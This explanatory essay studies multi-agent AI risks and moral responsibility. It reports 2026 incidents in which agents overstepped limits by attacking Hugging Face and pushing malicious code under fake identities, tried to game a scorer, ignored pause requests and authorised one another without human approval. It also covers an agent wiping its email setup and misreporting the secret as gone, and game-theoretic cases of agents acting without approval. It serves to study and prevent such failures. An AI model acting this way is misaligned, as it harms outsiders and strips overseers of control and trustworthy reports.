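Both studies use the single agent's behaviour as the target, but a higher safety score isn't always better. A program that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score because it catches every case of sepsis, but it costs $4,000 per patient and doesn't help doctors choose whom to treat. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with Opus 4.5, most single agents built programs that treated everyone by default. Teams more often built programs that selected patients, which cost less and missed a few cases. A hospital with a limited budget might reasonably prefer the team's program. A program that misses most cases, or a plan to profit from poor borrowers' late fees, is harder to defend.

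The researchers also designed the tasks so that safety would conflict with business goals. Srinivasan and colleagues chose their two programming tasks because the earlier study had already found a gap there. The results show that a team can resolve such a conflict differently from a single agent, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Many jobs involve no such conflict, and in some a second agent might catch a mistake that a single agent would miss.

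Nearly all the evidence comes from Claude models, and both studies used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. On the sepsis task, the gap was smaller for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1, but it was large again for Opus 4.6, 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the later study. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to expect that better models alone will remove the problem.

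### Agents that stop waiting for approval

People need to be able to stop agents as well as trust them to behave ethically. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action. The agent isn't sure how good the action would be for the human. If the human knows how good it would be and never makes mistakes, the agent does at least as well by waiting, because the human will block the action only if it's harmful.

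Humans do make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough may prefer to act. Suppose an action is worth *u* to the human, who approves it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The agent is therefore more willing to wait when it is less certain and less willing when the human is less reliable.

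*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each wait when alone may not wait as a group. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of two countries whose AI systems have detected a threat to undersea cables. Each system would wait for approval if the other were switched off. If both are running, each gets a payoff of 6 when both wait and 3 when both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. This makes both acting a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither system can do better by changing only its own choice.

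The two countries are rivals, but the same thing can happen when agents share a goal. Suppose a firm has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Both want to maximize the firm's profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. A manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes (β = 1), and would approve a campaign that loses 1 about 27% of the time. Each cell shows the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

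| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 cancels** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 cancels its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48). But if agent 2 launches or waits, agent 1 prefers to launch. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 waited, but agent 1 launches, so agent 2 does too. Both campaigns go ahead without the manager's approval.

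Agent 1 launches because waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. When agent 2 launches, adding campaign 1 changes the firm's profit by 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the profits of the two campaigns on their own. Agent 1 expects this change to be 0.384, with a variance (σ²) of 0.32. Under the formula, it would wait only if the expected change were 0.16 or less. When agent 2 cancels, the limit is 0.5, and agent 1 passes the test for waiting because its estimate of 0.48 is just below that.

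If the profits of the two campaigns added up, launching campaign 1 would always change the total by *u*₁, whatever agent 2 did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, any number of agents that would each wait alone would also wait together. This no longer holds if the campaigns affect each other's profits even slightly. Suppose an agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.4, and running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. The agent would wait if it were alone, but it would launch if the other agent did, because launching would then add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

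The main results cover two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs. Communication might help the two countries' systems, since each would wait if it were confident that the other would too. Communication would help the advertising agents only if it changed their beliefs, because agent 1 prefers to launch even when it knows that agent 2 will wait.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the combined effect of different agents' actions is roughly the sum of their separate effects, or rewarding agents for waiting together. The model also assumes that an agent can override the manager. If the advertising software refused to launch a campaign without the manager's approval, the agents' beliefs about each other's campaigns wouldn't matter.

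## What do the incidents of 2026 show about shared causes?

During two cybersecurity tests in July 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders without being told to. One test was at OpenAI and the other at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In both, the agents faced very hard tasks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off and no monitor that could step in as they worked. At OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work alone also formed a large group.

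### How separate agents found one another

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

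Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, a research group.

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident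 and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because of a mistaken belief. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped the attack would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. A lone agent with this belief would have wasted only its own time, but because these agents shared a board, the belief determined what hundreds of them worked on.

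### Did the group do more than its members could?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Their best evidence is a series of experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something for the others. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't normally find out what the scorer does next. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their runs had ended, and one revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

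Agents sometimes had to persuade one another to take these risks. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about giving up its own chance of success, but went ahead after others urged it to. Another agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents chosen at random had received work traceable to it.

The group also had the coordination problems seen in experiments. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as consent. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

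None of this establishes an emergent capability in the strict sense. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell how hard the milestones were, or how much of the coordination was helpful rather than distracting. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. A fair comparison would give one agent the whole group's budget and let it carry notes from one run to the next, so that it could also sacrifice a run to learn something. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

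The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI and far more material than three people could read. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although other agents running the same model had joined the attack. The investigators caught their AI assistants making mistakes and describing the attackers too charitably, and couldn't rule out that the assistants had lied. The numbers of agents and messages come largely from the board, so they are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

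### Why so few agents objected

When the attack spread, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

A few agents refused, and some that broke certain limits still respected others. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

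Only three to six agents in the records considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no way to reach a person, and some raised their concerns on the board instead. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but unlike Darley and Latané's experiment, the inquiry didn't compare groups with individuals working alone, so these agents might not have alerted a human on their own either.

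The board did change how some agents acted. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its next step would harm a real company's systems. Another agent, which no person had given the right to authorise anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

### OpenAI's decisions

The agents carried out the attack, but people at OpenAI had made several decisions that contributed to it.

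OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and training may have encouraged them to cheat. During one training run that contributed to the research model, elaborate attempts to cheat became more common, and the training process rewarded them. OpenAI also believes that training agents to cooperate on shared tasks taught them to look for partners where they weren't supposed to have any.

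OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its customers get because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

OpenAI already had programs that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on this test. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system may be better than the one it had in early July, so the estimate doesn't show exactly what monitoring would have achieved then.

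The company also missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The tests restarted on July 7. The leaders who dealt with the failure didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating. Different parts of the company, like the agents in a hidden profile, held facts that would have looked more serious together. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

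### What followed

OpenAI says that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. It blames weaknesses in training, safeguards and internal communication. The outside investigators did not judge OpenAI's conduct, because their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

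OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in all tests where they use tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them.

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. But someone must first notice that an agent needs stopping, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

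### The UK test of Mythos 5

UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs.

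In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that the agents caused real-world harm.

Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent, so this was not mainly a group failure. But one agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Unplanned cooperation grew out of one agent's messages, as at OpenAI.

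UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same with correct instructions.

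UK AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved. It had some warning, since the actions in the UK test began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

### What the tester and the developer published in October

On October 23, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved this way. In UK AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model simply hadn't realised that the maintainer was a real person. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, using simulated tools so that it couldn't harm anyone. They also edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test.

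With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A lack of information therefore can't fully explain the attack. Ignorance would be a poor excuse for a person who acted this way. Even if an AI system can't deserve blame, the result matters for judging its developer, because it suggests that training taught the model to give the right answer about an attack without reliably teaching it not to carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this a possible explanation, though they would need details of Anthropic's training to test it.

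Other models had this problem too. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Mythos 5 stood out for giving bad reasons to think that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file written for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers also use such tools.

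Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In its first statement, in August, Anthropic had instead stressed the need to discuss how to test such agents safely, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports. In a September assessment of other incidents, Anthropic found Mythos 5 unusually prone to biased reasoning and recklessness, but couldn't trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

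The two bodies also disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, suspected a test more often, and models that suspect a test generally don't attack. If awareness of testing is the main reason, their good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

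### Agents that take orders from strangers

At OpenAI, agents accepted orders from other agents that had no authority over them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in how agents respond to people. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and control of a computer, and some of the researchers tried to manipulate them. Several agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some disclosed private information or ran destructive commands.

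In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to protect a secret in an email. The agent had no tool for deleting the email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had lost a working email setup.

The researchers were looking for failures and selected eleven cases to describe, so their work doesn't show how common such failures are. But it does show that an agent can cause harm by helping the wrong person. In the invoice example, an agent with this weakness might change a supplier's bank details because a stranger asked it to.

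### Who caused, foresaw and could have prevented the harm

The table applies three of the tests for responsibility to each case, and covers attempted harm as well as actual harm.

| Case | Who caused it | Who could have foreseen it | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | The agents, and OpenAI through its training, choice of tasks and weaker safeguards | OpenAI, which had seen warning signs since late May | OpenAI, by monitoring the test or delaying the restart; Hugging Face, only by finding flaws that were then unknown |
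| UK test of Mythos 5 | The agent, UK AISI through the test conditions, and Anthropic through training | UK AISI, which knew the conditions, and Anthropic to the extent that it knew the model's tendencies | UK AISI, by limiting internet access or watching the test live; Anthropic, by training the model better; the maintainer, who did stop the malicious code |
| Lost email setup in *Agents of Chaos* | The agent, the person who made the request, and whoever gave the agent such broad control | Whoever set up the agent | The owner, by limiting whose orders the agent would follow and what it could delete |

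OpenAI had far more control than the employee in the invoice example, because it was the developer, the deployer and the supervisor. An earlier alert could have let it end the test before the breach. But the people who saw the first warnings didn't manage the restart, which makes it harder to hold any one employee responsible than the company. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

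In the UK test, different organisations held these roles. UK AISI controlled the conditions, while Anthropic was better placed to know how its model tended to behave. Each could have reduced the risk, but UK AISI could have done so by limiting what the model could reach on the internet, without needing to understand why it attacked.

Both organisations had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since a test with every safeguard on may not reveal what a model can do. But removing them also gave the organisations more reason to contain the agents in other ways. UK AISI now says that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

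## Can there be harm for which no one is morally responsible?

Blame requires control and knowledge, and when agents do the work, perhaps nobody has enough of both. Some philosophers think autonomous machines will regularly cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Others think somebody is nearly always to blame for taking a careless risk.

### The argument from learning machines

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the way people usually divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes what a machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

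No one can write a manual that predicts exactly what a machine will do if it keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to people's movements in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it can't predict a particular wait. Such a system learns by trial and error, so better programming wouldn't remove all its mistakes.

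The full argument has five steps:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could control it and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour in ways that its makers and users can neither predict nor control.
3. Its makers and users therefore don't deserve blame for that behaviour.
4. The machine can't deserve blame either.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for the harm it causes.

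Matthias defends the first three steps and adds that society can't realistically give up such machines. The fourth step comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

An agent can be hard to predict without learning in Matthias's sense. Even if its model stays fixed, its memory and other agents' messages affect what it does. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents joined an attack after finding one another on a message board.

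The third step is the weakest. Manufacturers often know how frequently their machines make mistakes, but Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't rule out any particular mistake. But blame doesn't usually require that much knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even if he knew only that speeding made an accident more likely. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, while many of his critics think it is the main one.

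### What would be missing

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets. The officer who sent it out resembles one who fires artillery and accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place, except that the aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its target. Sparrow argues that the more a weapon makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them.

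Sparrow thinks that the weapon itself could be responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but don't understand enough to bear responsibility themselves. Since a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

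*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, by Danaher, draws on psychological experiments suggesting that people want to punish wrongdoers in proportion to their guilt. An insurance fund can compensate victims, but it can't supply someone who deserves punishment. If a large team built the machine, each programmer's share of the blame may be far too small to match the harm it caused. Danaher's concern is that people will punish someone who doesn't deserve it, such as whichever worker stood closest, rather than that someone who deserves punishment will escape it.

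Blame isn't the only thing that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems:

- **Culpability:** an automated car is in an avoidable crash that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** a doctor can't explain to a patient why a program made a diagnosis.
- **Public accountability:** private contractors can't or won't say why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits.
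- **Active responsibility:** a manager sincerely believes that preventing her product's harmful effects isn't her job.

These problems need different solutions. A program that explains its diagnoses would help the doctor, but it wouldn't change the manager's view of her job.

### Many hands and many agents

Harm without a clear culprit predates machine learning. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in 1996. She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to several cancer patients in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed, so no single person's mistake explained the deaths and injuries.

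Agent teams combine the problem of many hands with Matthias's. In an office, an investigator can ask each person what they knew and why they acted. In a team of agents, some of the contributors are machines, which may not be able to deserve blame. The people involved may each have made only a small contribution and known little about the rest. Krook (2026) makes a similar connection between interacting agents and many hands in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*.

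Involving many agents and people in a crime doesn't by itself remove blame. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people online who don't know what they are helping with. Investigators may struggle to trace the crime to the user, but the user intended it and is to blame. It is more plausible that no one is morally responsible in another scenario, where the user asks for something lawful and the agent breaks the law on its own.

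The idea that no one is morally responsible is even more plausible when no agent does anything wrong. Suppose five neighbours each have an agent, made by a different company, that charges an electric car overnight as cheaply as possible. One night, electricity is cheapest at 2 a.m., and all five agents start charging then. The local transformer can support only three cars at once, so it fails. The power cut stops a sixth neighbour's oxygen machine, and the neighbour suffers brain damage. Each agent did what its owner asked and what its maker expected, and each maker had tested its agent carefully in a single home.

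Matthias's argument doesn't fit this case, because each agent behaved predictably. The only thing the five companies failed to predict was the combined result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise point out that responsibility gaps can arise in complex systems that don't learn.

### Could anyone have prevented it alone?

If one of the five agents had waited, the other four would still have overloaded the transformer. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a formal definition of responsibility that covers such cases. Under this definition, a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. If nobody had such an option, there is a responsibility gap.

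One example is a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, that must send a woman and a man in matching colours to an opening ceremony. The three choose separately and arrive in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match. But if Bob and Charles choose first and Ann sees their choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team breaks the rule.

In the charging example, there would still be a responsibility gap if the agents chose in turn and could see earlier bookings. Suppose three cars are booked for 2 a.m. when the fourth agent chooses. If that agent waits, the fifth can still overload the transformer, and if it doesn't, the fifth can no longer prevent the failure alone.

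This definition seems too generous in holding nobody responsible. If the fourth and fifth neighbours had booked by hand, knowing that the transformer was full and that someone's oxygen depended on it, we would blame them both. Jiang and Naumov's own example of clemency raises the same difficulty. A prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and a governor support mercy. If both refuse while knowing that the prisoner is innocent, both have done something terrible, even though neither could have saved him alone. A formal gap therefore doesn't prove that nobody deserves blame. We also have to ask what each person knew and how they responded.

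### Was someone careless?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks which behaviour a machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can't control or predict. She makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is to blame, however independently the vehicle acted. So is someone who knows that the risk is high and goes ahead, or who wants the vehicle to hurt people.

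A gap could therefore arise only if everyone took proper care. Königs doesn't rule this out, but says those who believe in gaps haven't specified when it happens. Sparrow already accepts that negligent designers are to blame. Danaher partly disagrees, because he thinks punishment requires at least gross negligence, so a programmer's ordinary lapse wouldn't be enough. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how bad a mistake has to be to deserve punishment.

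The charging example might be the kind of case Königs asks for. He sets aside the problem of many hands, although he expects some of his conclusions to carry over. Whether the companies took proper care depends on what they could have known. If nobody had reason to expect that agents from different makers would choose the same hour for charging, testing each one in a single home may have been reasonable. But Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment has shown that agents can crowd onto one resource when they see the same evidence. A company that knows about such results and still tests its agent only in isolation has a much weaker excuse.

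The electricity company may have less excuse still, since it set the prices and could have known the transformer's limit. The first power cut of this kind might be nobody's fault, but after a few, somebody should have acted. This gap in responsibility can close as people learn, as long as someone investigates the early failures and tells the others.

Simpson and Müller compared AI with bridges in 2016. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. By this comparison, we could treat AI accidents the same way if the makers kept the risk as low as technically possible and shared it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that this is still unsettled for AI. Their objection is even stronger for groups of agents, because a company may not know which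 other agents its own will meet.

### Is releasing the system already a fault?

Another way to avoid a gap is to blame people for releasing an unpredictable system. They may not have foreseen the particular harm, but they knew they couldn't foresee what the system would do, and they chose to take that risk.

Danaher has two objections to blaming designers: we don't usually blame the makers of useful devices for every misuse, and it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a misused device does what its user wants, while an autonomous agent may cause harm that nobody wants. The second is stronger, since someone who takes a small, reasonable risk for a good purpose hasn't done wrong just because harm results.

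The strength of this argument depends on how large the risk was and what precautions were possible. It works well against OpenAI, which ran agents with weakened safeguards and no live monitoring after seeing warning signs. It works less well against the charging companies, because each released a fairly predictable agent that was dangerous only in combination with others. Even if each company deserves a little blame for not testing combinations, those small amounts don't obviously add up to full blame for the neighbour's injury.

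Danaher also considers making senior managers responsible for whatever their company's robots do, much as military commanders are responsible for their troops. If companies knew the rule in advance, punishing them under it would be fairer, and they would have a reason to build in safety measures. Danaher accepts that this might work, despite several pitfalls. But with five companies, there would be five commanders, none with authority over the other companies' agents.

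### Do we need someone to blame?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that if responsibility gaps arise only when everyone has taken care, careless people still face blame, punishment and demands for compensation.

Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument about war. He argues that an army can spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and use no more force than necessary, even if nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow thinks that having someone accept responsibility for a death shows respect for the dead person. Königs answers that people can express respect in other ways, and that killing fewer civilians expresses it best.

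His reply about incentives assumes that somebody has a duty to take care over the result. The engineer had that duty for her vehicle, but it isn't clear who had it for the five cars together. Each company could take good care of its own agent and leave the combined load to someone else. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this an active responsibility gap, and it can exist before anyone does anything blameworthy.

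Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about what "gap" means. Königs defines a gap as the absence of a responsible person because of a machine's autonomy. He says that if the definition also required that holding someone responsible be appropriate, he would deny that gaps exist.

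In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome when every option sacrifices something important. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. We could pretend that the choice isn't tragic, or make the doctor carry the burden of it. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare the doctor some of that burden, but then nobody would be fully responsible for the result. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and warns that some autonomous systems may make the burden heavier.

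The argument doesn't apply to the five cars, because nobody faced a tragic choice. Two of the cars could have charged an hour later with hardly any loss, but the agents hid this option from the people who could have chosen it.

### Control instead of blame

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think there is no responsibility gap when a machine causes harm, because either nobody did wrong or some designer, manufacturer or regulator is indirectly to blame. They think philosophers should worry instead about a "control gap", in which a machine isn't under good enough control to keep its risks morally acceptable. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) makes a related proposal to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

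This view fits the charging example, where each company could control its own agent but nobody controlled the total load. The solution is to give someone that control, for example by letting the electricity company take bookings and refuse a fourth car. Paliskara and colleagues found a similar solution for group orders, which succeeded more often when an agent could not pay until it had read its messages. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also favour designing for control, which they call "meaningful human control".

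Better control prevents future power cuts, but the injured neighbour may still want someone to explain the one that happened. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm that their systems cause, even when they aren't at fault. Similarly, a parent whose young child breaks someone's window should apologise and help to put things right, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented it.

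*Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* argues that a commander cannot come to deserve blame and punishment for whatever a weapon does simply by agreeing to it in advance. It argues that people can still make themselves answerable by saying so, even after the harm has happened. Others may then demand an explanation from them.

A voluntary declaration helps only if someone is willing to make it, and each of the five charging companies could point out that the transformer would have failed even without its car. Goetze's duty is firmer because it doesn't depend on a company's consent. But five companies would then owe the neighbour an explanation, and none could give a complete one from its own records. To take responsibility, they would have to share their records with competitors.

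### Could the agents themselves be responsible?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technological beings. People already hold one another responsible in different ways, by judging someone's character, asking for reasons or imposing penalties, and some of these ways may suit a machine better than others.

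We can ask an agent why it acted and correct it afterwards, but it's less clear that this amounts to holding it morally responsible. Developers also correct ordinary software, and nobody thinks the software deserves blame. Even if an update made the five charging agents spread out their charging times, the neighbour might still feel that nobody had answered for the injury.

Sparrow's argument against blaming machines depends on suffering. He admits that we could lock up or destroy a robot, or fine it if it earned wages, but argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to pity. We would also have to feel that punishing the wrong robot did it a serious wrong. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet these conditions, and notes that if they did, armies would have to care about losing them as much as about losing soldiers.

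In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. *Punishing Robots* proposes punishing the machines as a solution. Even someone who rejects Sparrow's view of punishment must decide what to punish, which is difficult with AI agents. Thousands of copies of an agent may run on the same model, and many of them stop when their task is over. Deleting one copy does little if the next starts in the same state. Retraining the model would change all the copies, including those that did nothing wrong.

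Other objections don't rely on suffering. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can't choose not to act as it does. Danaher doubts that robots have real beliefs and intentions, and adds that even a machine with a mind like ours in other respects might not respond to moral reasons. In UK AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 could usually say that an attack would harm a real person, and still attacked. That might suggest that the model knows better and deserves blame, or that it produces correct moral sentences that don't guide what it does. The experiments don't settle which is right.

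People may blame machines whether or not the machines deserve it. Danaher reports that Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people were more willing to blame a delivery robot when it was more autonomous, and less willing when it explained what it was doing. These findings suggest that a company could escape criticism by making its robots look independent and keeping them hard to understand.

### Could the group be responsible?

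We often blame a company without blaming every employee. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. A company's procedures can give it these abilities. A committee can reach a decision that no member would have made alone, so the company's judgement isn't just the sum of its employees' judgements.

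Suppose the deployer in the invoice example is a company that set the release rule, collected reports of the reading agent's mistakes and could have changed the rule. The company may be to blame for the lost $100,000 even if the employee isn't and each manager saw only some of the reports. The company acts partly through the agents, much as it acts through its staff. OpenAI is a similar case, since the warning signs were spread across different parts of the company.

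The five charging agents don't form such a group. They have no common goal, no way of making joint decisions and no control over one another, and the companies that made them are no better organised. If we blamed "the group", we would only be naming the people and programs that happened to be involved. OpenAI's agents on the message board come closer to being such a group, because they divided work, followed a coordinator and sometimes vetoed one another's plans. But an agent could authorise an attack just by posting "GO". A group that works this way has some control over its actions but little ability to judge whether they are right.

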